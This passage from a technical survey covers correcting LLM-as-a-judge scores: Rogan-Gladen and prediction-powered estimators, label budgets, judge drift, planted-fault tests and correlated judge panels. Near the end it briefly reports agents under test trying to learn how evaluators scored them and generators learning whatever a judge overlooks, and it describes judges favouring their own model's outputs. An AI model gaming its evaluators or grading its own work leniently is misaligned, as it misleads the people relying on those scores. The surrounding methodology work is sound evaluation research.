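p = aθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (a + c − 1)θ + (1 − c), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (a + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Its denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts wrong items as often as correct ones. No correction is possible when J is 0.

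The agent-memory study by Yuan and colleagues provides real numbers. It compared nine ways of storing and retrieving past conversations, with an LLM judge marking the answers, and people relabelled 200 of them:

| Human label | Judge: correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 129 | 7 | 136 |
| Wrong | 9 | 55 | 64 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

The acceptance rate is 129/136 = 0.949, the catch rate is 55/64 = 0.859, and J is 0.808. A judged pass rate of 80% corrects to (0.80 − 0.141) / 0.808, or about 82%, and one of 40% corrects to about 32%.

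### Why the bias changes sign

The same judge understates one score and overstates the other because false fails come only from correct answers and false passes only from wrong ones, so the number of each depends on the true pass rate. Of 1,000 answers with a true pass rate of 82%, the judge would wrongly fail about 42 and wrongly pass about 25, so the score comes out too low. At a true pass rate of 32%, it would wrongly fail about 16 and wrongly pass about 96, so the score comes out too high.

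The two errors cancel when θ = (1 − c) / (2 − a − c), which is 73% for this judge. Scores are too high when θ is below that value and too low when it is above, so the judge makes systems look more alike than they are. A true difference of 10 points shows up as about 8.

In the agent-memory study, average judged accuracy was 57.1% with keyword search and 77.2% with the best retrieval method. The correction changes these to 53% and 78%, which widens the gap from 20 points to 25. The correction assumes the judge had the same error rates under both methods, which can't be checked because there is no separate confusion matrix for each.

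### What a sample stratified by verdict measures

Yuan and colleagues stratified their 200 answers by the judge's verdict, so the sample directly measures only how often each verdict is right. The judge was right on 129 of its 138 passes (93.5%) and 55 of its 62 fails (88.7%). The acceptance and catch rates may therefore need reweighting.

In this case they probably need no adjustment. The sample contains 69% passes, and the judge's average pass rate over the nine configurations was also 69%. But suppose the team had chosen 100 passes and 100 fails, a natural way to see enough of both. With the same reliability per verdict, the expected table is:

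| Human label | Judge: correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 93.5 | 11.3 | 104.8 |
| Wrong | 6.5 | 88.7 | 95.2 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A naive reading of this gives an acceptance rate of 0.89 and a catch rate of 0.93, so the judge seems careless with correct answers and very good at catching wrong ones. The correction would then raise a judged score of 80% to 89% and leave a judged score of 40% unchanged.

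Weighting each column by its share of the full set divided by its share of the sample restores the original table. Here, the passes get a weight of 0.69/0.50 = 1.38 and the fails get 0.31/0.50 = 0.62. An evaluator can do this only if the paper reports the judge's overall pass rate on the full set.

### Three or more classes

With more classes, each judged share is a sum over the true classes, and correcting the shares means solving several equations at once. An example is the matrix from the first section in which Yuan and colleagues' judge sorted wrong answers by cause. Besides retrieval failures and utilisation failures (information found but misused), it has a small third class, hallucinations, where the answer contradicts what the system found. Dividing each row by its total gives:

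| Human label | Judge: retrieval | Judge: utilisation | Judge: hallucination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retrieval (154) | 0.955 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Utilisation (39) | 0.410 | 0.590 | 0 |
| Hallucination (7) | 0 | 0.143 | 0.857 |

If r, u and h are the true shares, the columns give three equations:

- judged retrieval = 0.955r + 0.410u
- judged utilisation = 0.045r + 0.590u + 0.143h
- judged hallucination = 0.857h

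Solving these equations is the same as inverting the confusion matrix. For the most accurate configuration, the judge attributed 11.4% of all questions to retrieval failures, 6.2% to utilisation failures and 1.2% to hallucinations. The corrected figures are 7.8%, 9.6% and 1.4%, which makes utilisation a larger problem than retrieval. Yuan and colleagues conclude that systems fail mostly at retrieval. After correction, this still holds for keyword search with the same storage method (34% retrieval failures against 6% utilisation failures), but it may not hold for their best system.

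The corrected figures are uncertain, though, because the 0.590 is based on 39 answers and has a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.73. Across that interval alone, utilisation failures range from 7.6% to 13.4% of questions, and at the lower end of that range retrieval is again the bigger problem.

The corrected shares are unstable because the first two rows are similar. The judge labels 95% of retrieval failures and 41% of utilisation failures as "retrieval", a difference of 0.54, so an error of one point in a judged share moves the corrected share by 1/0.54, or nearly two points. If the judge labelled 85% of utilisation failures as "retrieval", the same error would move the corrected share by almost ten points. If the rows were identical, the equations would have no unique solution. Corrected shares can also be negative, for example if the judge attributed only 3% of a system's failures to utilisation,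 which is less than the 4.5% expected from mislabelled retrieval failures alone.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated reviews with six grades, using 1,000 items and 200 labels. The simulated judge overused the middle grades. It gave "weak accept" to 312 items on average when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced this to 265. For "weak reject", the correction turned an overestimate of 22 into an underestimate of 20, and the standard error rose from 3.4 to 11.8. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare classes or assuming that the judge confuses only neighbouring grades. For a fault tree, merging "partly correct" with one of its neighbours would often be sensible.

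### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the score without estimating acceptance and catch rates:

1. The judge grades every item.
2. Experts label a random sample of the same system's items.
3. The evaluator subtracts the judge's pass rate in that sample from the experts' pass rate.
4. The evaluator adds the difference to the judge's pass rate on the remaining items.

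In the 200-answer sample, the judge passed 69% of the answers and the humans passed 68%. The judge's nine false passes and seven false fails nearly cancel, so the correction is −1 point.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ, which determines how far the estimate follows the judge:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judged pass rate on the remaining items − judged pass rate in the sample)

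Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. PPI++ picks the λ that minimises the variance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that λ = 1/J gives exactly the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The methods therefore differ only in the weight they give to a change in the judge's pass rate.

The next table applies all four to the 200 labels, treated as a simple random sample. The margins of error are for a further 1,540 judged answers (the size of the benchmark) from the same source. The last two columns reuse the labels for a different system whose answers the judge passed 80% or 40% of the time:

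| Method | λ | Margin, same source | Other system, judged 80% | Other system, judged 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human labels only | 0 | ±6.5 points | 68% | 68% |
| PPI | 1 | ±4.5 points | 79% | 39% |
| PPI++ | 0.73 | ±4.2 points | 76% | 47% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.24 | ±5.4 points | 82% | 32% |

If the judge's acceptance and catch rates are the same for the other system, the correct values are 82% and 32%, and only Rogan-Gladen gives them. For new answers from the same source, all four methods are valid, and PPI++ is the most precise.

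These two facts explain why the papers seem to disagree. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it stays unbiased when the true pass rate changes. In their simulation, the judge had an acceptance rate of 0.9 and a catch rate of 0.7, and the true pass rate was 50%. If the calibration set has a pass rate of 25%, PPI gives 40% on average instead. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, assume that the labelled items are a random sample of the items to be scored. Under this assumption, they prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that for two classes no estimator beats a well-tuned PPI++.

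### Intervals, and whether the judge helps at all

An interval for the corrected score has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. For Rogan-Gladen, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of items that only the judge graded, m₀ is the number of labelled items that humans called wrong, and m₁ is the number they called correct. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For small samples, Lee and colleagues first add one success and one failure to the counts behind a and c, make a similar adjustment to p, and shift the interval's centre slightly.

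For a judged score of 80% on 1,540 answers, this correction gives an interval of 77% to 87%. Treating the judge's verdicts as the truth would give 78% to 82%. For a judged score of 40%, the corrected interval is 22% to 39%. It is wider mainly because the catch rate, which was measured on only 64 labelled answers, matters more when most answers are wrong.

Lee and colleagues checked the formula in 10,000 simulated evaluations per setting, each with 1,000 judged items and 200 labels. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals from the raw score almost never did, except near a few pass rates. They also tested the formula on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. With a tenth of the votes as labels, the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits and were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

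The same method did much worse in Chen and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena. They used three pairs of models, two judges and only 41 to 49 labels, and computed 90% intervals, which should be narrower than 95% intervals. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were still 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which made them almost uninformative. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and dividing by such a small J magnifies every error in the estimated rates. In simulations with a J of 0.2, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

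PPI++ produced intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide on the Arena data, with roughly the right coverage. The textbook formula gives a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from 41 to 49 human votes alone, so the judges don't seem to have added any precision.

Lee and colleagues show that, under Rogan-Gladen, a judge with equal acceptance and catch rates must reach about 85.4% on both before it can beat the plain average of the human labels, however many items it grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough. The table of margins shows that the agent-memory judge is good enough. The fault-tree judge from the first section, with an acceptance rate of 95% and a catch rate of 70%, isn't good enough at any pass rate. An evaluator with that judge would get a more precise score from the engineers' labels alone, or could use PPI++, which gives a weak judge little weight.

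### How many human labels, and for which items

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from the number of human labels a study would need without a judge, n\*. If the judge grades N items in total, the experts need to label about

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n\* − ρ²)

of them, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels. For two classes, this is the Matthews coefficient. The agent-memory judge has a ρ of 0.81 and a ρ² of 0.66, so matching the precision of 200 human labels takes about 74 labels and 1,540 verdicts.

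Adding verdicts soon stops helping, because as their number N grows, the number of labels needed only falls toward a floor of n\*(1 − ρ²), here 67. The floor is higher when wrong items are rare, because the Matthews coefficient is lower. A judge with a catch rate of 0.90 and an acceptance rate of 0.95 can save up to 72% of the labels when half of the items are wrong, but only about 41% when 5% are wrong.

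Kim also allocates more labels to the kinds of item that the judge grades less reliably. In one example with 500 items of each kind, ρ² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.3 for the other, and the design that needs the fewest labels uses 33 for the kind with the higher ρ² and 61 for the other. Compared with even sampling, this approach saves at most about 13% of the labels in the cases she tried. For fault trees, it would mean labelling a larger share of the gates than of the event texts if a pilot showed that the judge was worse at gates.

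With Rogan-Gladen, the labels also have to be divided between correct and wrong items. Lee and colleagues recommend a pilot of about ten of each, followed by a ratio of

wrong / correct ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − c)/(1 − a))

For the agent-memory judge at a judged pass rate of 40%, the ratio is about 2.5 wrong answers to each correct one, or 143 wrong and 57 correct out of 200. This split would reduce the margin of error from about 8 points to 6. At a judged pass rate of 80%, the ratio reverses, to 58 wrong and 142 correct.

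Nobody knows which items are wrong until an expert has labelled them. Oversampling the items the judge failed is a quicker way to find errors, but it inflates the catch rate, as in the sample with 100 passes and 100 fails, so the results must be weighted. Planted errors avoid the problem if they are as hard for the judge to detect as natural ones.

Lee and colleagues' example of a label budget looks too optimistic. They say that about 200 evenly divided labels give an interval narrower than 0.1 when the acceptance rate is 0.9, the catch rate is 0.7 and the judged pass rate is 30%. Their formula seems to require about 360, and the interval is that narrow only because the estimate is zero and the interval's lower half is cut off. At a judged pass rate of 50%, 200 labels give an interval about 0.21 wide, and narrowing it to 0.1 would take nearly 900.

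The label budget also has to cover choosing candidate judges, fitting the correction and selecting among the results, which *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) counts separately. An evaluator who uses 200 labels to pick the best of several judges and then estimates its error rates from the same 200 will probably overrate that judge. All these formulas also assume independent items, so nodes from the same fault tree provide less information than the same number of independent nodes.

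### When the error rates belong to another system

The main attraction of Rogan-Gladen is that one calibration set can be reused for every new system. This is also its main danger, because a judge can treat different generators differently, as the earlier results on state machines suggested. Suppose the 200 labels come from an old system with a true pass rate of 82%. The new system's true pass rate is 80%, but its mistakes are subtler, and the judge catches only 70% of them, compared with 86% of the old system's.

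The judge would pass 80.3% of the old system's answers and 81.9% of the new system's. Correcting these figures with the old error rates gives 82% and 84%. The correction therefore increases the new system's apparent lead from 1.6 points to 2, even though the new system is actually 2 points worse.

In general, the error in the new system's corrected score is

[θ × (change in acceptance rate) − (1 − θ) × (change in catch rate)] / J

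where θ is the new system's true pass rate and J comes from the old labels. The raw comparison has this error too, without the division by J, but it also shrinks the true difference. The correction undoes the shrinking and magnifies the rest. For two very different systems that can be a good trade. For two close ones there is hardly any difference to restore, so the correction can easily do harm.

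Fiedler found a severe case in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a judge saw their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
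|---|---:|---:|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels from each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's rates to Gemma therefore treated many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong, and the interval did not reflect this error. Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but J was only 0.09 for Gemma, so the Rogan-Gladen interval covered almost any result. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the size. The overstatement may be due to chance in the single random split into labelled and test questions, which all the methods shared.

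### How often it happens between versions

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) measured the problem in the comparison developers make most often, between a new version and the old one. The main data are 20 pairs of successive configurations of a coding agent, with 250 software issues for each. The project's own tests decided whether a fix worked, and three LLM judges looked only at the code changes.

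In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's error rates differed detectably between the two versions. In eight, the judge's interval showed an improvement that the test results couldn't establish. Correcting with the old version's error rates increased the comparison's average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of that increase comes from dividing by a small, noisy J, which would add error even if the judge had the same error rates on both versions.

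The judges also accepted a larger share of failed fixes from more capable agents, even after Li allowed for task difficulty. The same pattern appeared with a second agent framework on the same issues. If it also holds for fault trees and specifications, a catch rate measured on last year's generator will be too high for a more capable generator this year, and the corrected score will overstate the progress.

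A judge can also penalise a habit that has nothing to do with success. In a test of two customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it marked down a procedure that the official scoring did not count.

A judge's error rates can change even when only the prompt given to the models being scored changes. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, using prompts that pressed them in different ways to say these existed. The automatic scorer that flagged unsupported claims had an overall F1 of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% across the prompts. On 300 matched cases, one kind of pressure raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. The reference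 labels came from another language model, so the study shows that the disagreement between two automatic raters varies with the prompt, but not which rater is right.

### Remedies, including bounded error rates

The most direct remedy is for experts to label both systems' outputs on the same tasks, which Li recommends over any transferred correction. The judge's verdicts then add little. With 80 labelled tasks, including them narrowed the interval for the difference between the systems by only 5%, about as much as labelling eight more tasks would. Two versions of a system mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the difference depends on the few tasks where their results differ, and the judge isn't precise enough on those.

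Correcting each system separately works less well unless the calibration sets are large. Crayton tried this with 48 labelled responses per prompt, and the interval for the difference ran from −15 to +20 points.

Fiedler proposes estimating J for each system and checking whether the difference is close to zero. This needs labels from every system, which gives up much of the saving, at least until an evaluator has shown that the judge is stable for a given family of systems. Passing the check also isn't enough to justify a shared correction. On the mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction produced a confident lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. A small calibration set can easily miss a difference in J that matters in a close comparison.

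Evaluators can correct for the change if they know its cause. Lee and colleagues suggest using separate matrices for, say, short and long answers, weighted by how often each system produces each kind. That would help if a new generator simply writes longer event descriptions, but not if it makes new kinds of mistakes.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the pass rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that best explain both the human labels and the judge-only verdicts. They restrict the error rates to intervals calculated from the human labels, by default 75% credible intervals. For the agent-memory sample, these intervals would limit the catch rate to between about 0.80 and 0.90 and the acceptance rate to between about 0.92 and 0.96.

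The bounds stop a few odd labels from pushing the estimate to an implausible value, but they introduce some bias if the true rates lie outside them. On data about toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar estimators. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and applying bounds within each group reduced the error by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce.

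This method assumes that the human labels and the judge-only verdicts come from the same system, so it doesn't solve the transfer problem. But bounds on the error rates can show how much a transferred score depends on them. Suppose that, after looking at several generators, an evaluator assumes only that the catch rate is between 0.70 and 0.90 and the acceptance rate between 0.90 and 0.97. A judged pass rate of 80% is then compatible with any true pass rate from 75% to 88%, before allowing for sampling error. If a competing system's range overlaps with this one, the verdicts alone aren't enough to rank the two systems.

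## Relying on a judge in an evaluation pipeline

A score averages many verdicts, so some of a judge's errors cancel out, and evaluators can estimate the rest. A team that uses the verdicts to decide which items an engineer checks has no such protection, because nobody looks again at an item the judge passed. Suppose a batch of 1,000 fault-tree nodes contains 50 wrong ones, and the judge has a catch rate of 0.90 and an acceptance rate of 0.95. These are the expected counts:

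| Human label | Judge: correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 902.5 | 47.5 | 950 |
| Wrong | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 907.5 | 92.5 | 1,000 |

An engineer who checks only the flagged nodes reads about 93 instead of 1,000 and finds 45 of the 50 errors, leaving 5 in the analysis.

### What a false pass costs

Whether that is a good bargain depends on what each kind of error costs. Let a false fail cost 1 unit, the time for an unnecessary check, and a false pass cost K units. If the judge gives a score rather than a bare verdict, the team can choose the cutoff. Here are three cutoffs for the same 1,000 nodes, with invented rates:

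| Cutoff | Catch rate | Acceptance rate | False passes | False fails | Cost, K = 1 | Cost, K = 10 | Cost, K = 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lenient | 0.70 | 0.99 | 15 | 9.5 | 24.5 | 159.5 | 1,509.5 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 97.5 | 547.5 |
| Strict | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1 | 190 | 191 | 200 | 290 |

The lenient cutoff has the lowest expected loss when K is below about 4, and the strict one does when K is above about 36. In general, failing a node reduces expected loss whenever the probability that the node is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + K), which is 9% for K = 10 and 1% for K = 100.

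The best cutoff also depends on how many of the generator's nodes are wrong. If half were wrong, the strict cutoff would be best once a false pass was about twice as harmful as a false fail.

The judge also stops being useful as a filter when missed errors are serious enough. At the middle cutoff, it passes about 180 correct nodes for each wrong one, so if missing an error is worse than making 180 unnecessary checks, it is better to check the passed nodes too. Overlooking a missing power supply could easily be that serious, but overlooking a vague description of a pump failure probably wouldn't be, so using one value of K for the whole tree is a simplification.

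Netflix uses LLM judges to check short explanations of why it recommends a title, and it prioritizes catching bad explanations over accepting good ones. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tune the judges' rubrics with a weight of 3 on the catch rate, 1 on the acceptance rate, and 1 on rejecting an explanation for the right reason. The catch rate gets the most weight because a bad explanation that passes reaches members, while a good one that fails is only rewritten or dropped.

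When error rates are weighted 3 to 1, the relative weight of individual errors also depends on the share of bad items. About 54% of the explanations in Netflix's initial labelled set were bad, so the weights make one false pass count as much as 2.6 false fails. On a set with 5% bad items, the same weights would make one false pass count as much as 57 false fails. Anyone who reuses the 3-to-1 weighting should first calculate this ratio for their own data.

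### Testing a judge with planted faults

Planting faults in correct work can supply the wrong items that a natural sample lacks. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) plants them in runs of a simulated customer-support agent that handles refunds. A script produces correct runs, then a program makes one edit at a known step and replays the run, so the label is exact without human grading.

The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six faults. One judge, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. The same model also graded with every step in view and an instruction to check each one. Eight fixed rules served as a comparison. The table gives catch rates, with false alarms in the last row:

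| Fault | Rules | Judge sees reply | Judge checks steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Looks up an invented product code | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before finishing | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 50% | 18% |
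| Clean runs flagged | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the judge that sees only the reply gets the same input as for the clean run and can't detect them. It flags 34% to 76% of these runs because that is how often it flags clean runs of the same kind.

Mohammadi shows this by subtracting the rate at which the judge flags each fault's clean original from the rate at which it flags the faulty version. The result is Youden's J calculated on matched pairs. It is zero for those four faults and 0.16 over all six, compared with 0.83 for the judge that checks steps. Without matching, subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from the overall catch rate would have given 0.28.

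A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, caught 99% of the faults but also flagged every clean run as faulty.

If 5% of runs were faulty, only 9% of the reply-only judge's flags would be correct. The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, and if that rate held, all of its flags would be correct. But 100 clean runs can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, and at that rate only 55% of its flags would be correct. Narrowing this range requires more clean runs rather than more planted faults.

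### Where planted faults differ from real ones

Planted faults increase the number of wrong items and can include errors that experts overlook. If the experts and the judge both miss a fault, a matrix based on the experts' labels counts it as an agreed pass.

The weakness of planted faults is that they test the judge only on faults somebody thought of. Mohammadi also ran Qwen2.5 as the agent 60 times, and the rules or an outcome check found faults in 13 of those runs, all early stops. The step-checking judge caught 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops (88%) under the same set-up. The 95% interval for 6 of 13 is 23% to 71%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. All 7 runs the judge missed ended with a reply that read like a resolution, while none of the planted early stops did.

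Fifty planted faults can also include only a few distinct ones. The fifty invented promises were repeats of just four sentences. The judge caught the one about a voucher all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 appearances in total, so its 18% detection rate mostly reflects how often the voucher sentence was used.

An evaluation team can test a judge on fault trees by editing a tree that experts have checked and having the judge grade both versions. Comparing the minimal cut sets of the two versions confirms that each edit changes the tree's logic. Varying the wording and position of the edits matters more than the number of edits.

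### Judges grading their own models

Teams often use the same model, or a closely related one, to generate work and to grade it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether this biases the grades even when the criteria are objective. Twelve models wrote code and judged whether each program would pass each of 5,685 unit tests. Running the tests showed which judgments were correct.

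The measure is how often a judge wrongly passes its own model's failures, divided by how often it wrongly passes the failures of unrelated models. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but close to 1 for two of the three Gemma models. On simple instructions such as "no commas", it ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the twelve ratios were clearly above 1.

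GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it sounds, because 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the ratio also means that GPT-5 passed at most 5% of the unrelated models' failures. The ratio may come from repeated mistakes rather than favouritism, because a model that misread a problem while writing the code could easily misread it the same way while grading.

The effect on a score depends on how much of the work is wrong. Suppose that 20% of nodes are wrong and the judge passes 10% of other models' errors. Passing its own model's errors at 1.5 times that rate adds 1 point to that model's score, and passing them at 6 times that rate adds 10 points. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, Pombal and colleagues found shifts of up to 10 points, measured against a panel of other models.

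The evidence is mixed on whether hiding the generator's name prevents a judge from favouring its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every medical judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and concealing the names changed the bias by only about 8%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no self-preference in blind grading when the models judged selections from a shared list, which carry no writing style. In that study, labelling a selection as the judge's own was enough to raise its score.

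The two results are compatible if the bias comes partly from the label and partly from the text itself. A fault tree has little writing style but much reasoning, so it isn't clear which result applies. The state-machine study found no sign of self-preference in Claude. Concealing names has no downside, but it is a better precaution to use a judge from another model family and measure a separate catch rate for each generator.

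### Panels that make the same mistakes

Adding more judges helps only if they err on different items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority of 100 human labels was the reference. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and the formula for clustered nodes also works for votes:

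effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The judges' errors may coincide partly because two thirds of the items were chosen for medium or high disagreement among people. On those items, a judge marked wrong has often sided with a human minority.

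A unanimous vote was weaker evidence of a correct label than it seems. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. Independent judges of this quality would hardly ever all agree on a wrong label. Sending every split vote to a person would still have put about 251 of the panel's 280 errors under review, but it would have meant reviewing 681 of the 1,000 items.

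*SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, found almost the same thing: its 21 judge set-ups were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. Voting still helped, as the panel outperformed each of its members.

Repeated votes from one model add the least. In Mohammadi's test, a majority vote over three samples from the step-checking judge took three times as long as a single verdict and brought no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three samples flagged a problem.

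### When the judge changes after validation

A confusion matrix applies only to the judge model and prompt that were validated, and companies often replace models behind the same interface. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested two changes to a judge, using chatbot answers and summaries that people had already rated. Switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash raised most of the average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the model but telling it to score strictly lowered the summaries' average scores by 0.10 to 0.23, and only 26% of the summaries kept the same overall score.

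The software that runs the model can also affect a judge's verdicts. Mohammadi repeated the August tests in October with the same model weights and instructions but a newer version of the serving software. The reply-only judge changed its verdict on 111 of 400 runs, while the step-checking judge changed 8. Verdicts based on little evidence are probably the easiest to change.

A newer model's scores won't necessarily be closer to people's. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), one score for unnecessary confirmations was about twice the human value with GPT-4.1 and about half of it with GPT-5.

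The safeguard is to keep a fixed set of human-labelled items and have the judge regrade it after every change. Li tested a version that regrades continuously, using simulated streams of 1,200 items. With 200 human-labelled items and one regraded for every five new items, it detected the change of model in 60 of 60 streams of chatbot answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 human-labelled items and one regraded for every twenty new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams of each kind.

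It is common to run an ordinary significance test after each new item, but on the chatbot answers this raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Li's method uses a test that stays valid no matter how often someone checks the results.

An engineering team that works in batches can regrade the whole set, but with a small set it will miss moderate changes in the judge. Suppose the set contains 40 wrong nodes and the judge used to catch 36. If the judge now catches 32 of those 36 and none of the other four, an exact paired test gives p = 0.125, which is weak evidence of a general decline. The smallest change that brings p below 0.05 is six nodes, all in the same direction.

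A fixed set also can't show that the incoming work has changed. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people as new kinds of cases arrive, and that a prompt fix for one failure can make the judge fail on cases it used to handle well. A prompt change therefore needs the same full regrading as a model change.

### Optimising against the judge

A pipeline that selects work by the judge's verdict also favors work the judge wrongly approves. At Netflix, a rejected explanation goes back to the generator with the judge's reason, and the generator gets up to three more attempts. In a test on 1,000 explanations, the share that passed rose with each retry, up to twelve retries.

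Suppose the generator can't get a particular item right, and the judge catches each wrong draft with probability 0.90, independently of the others. The chance that a wrong draft gets through is 10% on the first attempt, 34% after three retries and 75% after twelve. In reality, the verdicts on similar drafts won't be independent, which should lower these figures, but the judge's reasons could raise them by showing the generator what to reword.

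Retries can still be worthwhile because many rejected drafts are fixable, but the higher pass rate doesn't necessarily mean higher quality. Netflix's test counted only the judge's verdicts, so it doesn't show how many of the drafts that passed after retries deserved to pass. A validation study for such a pipeline needs separate confusion matrices for first drafts and revised ones.

Training a generator on the judge's score should have a stronger version of the same effect, since the generator can learn whatever the judge reliably overlooks. Kong and colleagues suggest such training as future work, and Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop when a model trains on its own verdicts. Neither team trained a generator this way and then had people grade its output, so neither paper shows how large the effect is. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that agents under test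 had tried to find out how evaluators were scoring them.

The practical defence is to keep some expert labels out of the process that improves the generator. If the judge's pass rate rises but the experts' pass rate on a random sample doesn't, the generator is only getting better at passing the judge.

### Checks that need no judge

Fixed rules can't drift and don't favour any model. The eight rules in Mohammadi's study caught every planted fault in four of the six categories, with no false alarms and at practically no cost. They missed every fault in the other two categories because no rule checked the choice of lookup or the text of the reply.

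Adding the rules to the step-checking judge would have raised the number of faults caught only from 257 to 259 out of 300, because both are poor at detecting invented promises. The main benefit of the rules is that they keep working if the judge changes.

A rule can also fit the test too closely. Mohammadi later added a rule requiring the script's exact order of steps. It caught all 50 redundant lookups with no false alarms on the clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that had passed the other rules. Some of those runs skipped an eligibility check before handing the case to a person, so some of the flags may be correct, depending on what the procedure requires. In fault trees, rules are safest for exactly defined properties such as cycles.

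### Combined scores and review triggers

Two of the York researchers behind the GPT-4 fault-tree experiments later examined how to build a safety argument around a judge. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, simulated a clinic that assesses patients before surgery. One model, acting as the anaesthetist, lists the patient's risks, and other models do the same as specialists. A judge then compares the lists on five measures:

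| Measure | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist also lists | 30% |
| Critical items, defined in advance for each specialism | 30% |
| Correct and specific statements | 20% |
| Order of priority | 10% |
| Agreement on what to do | 10% |

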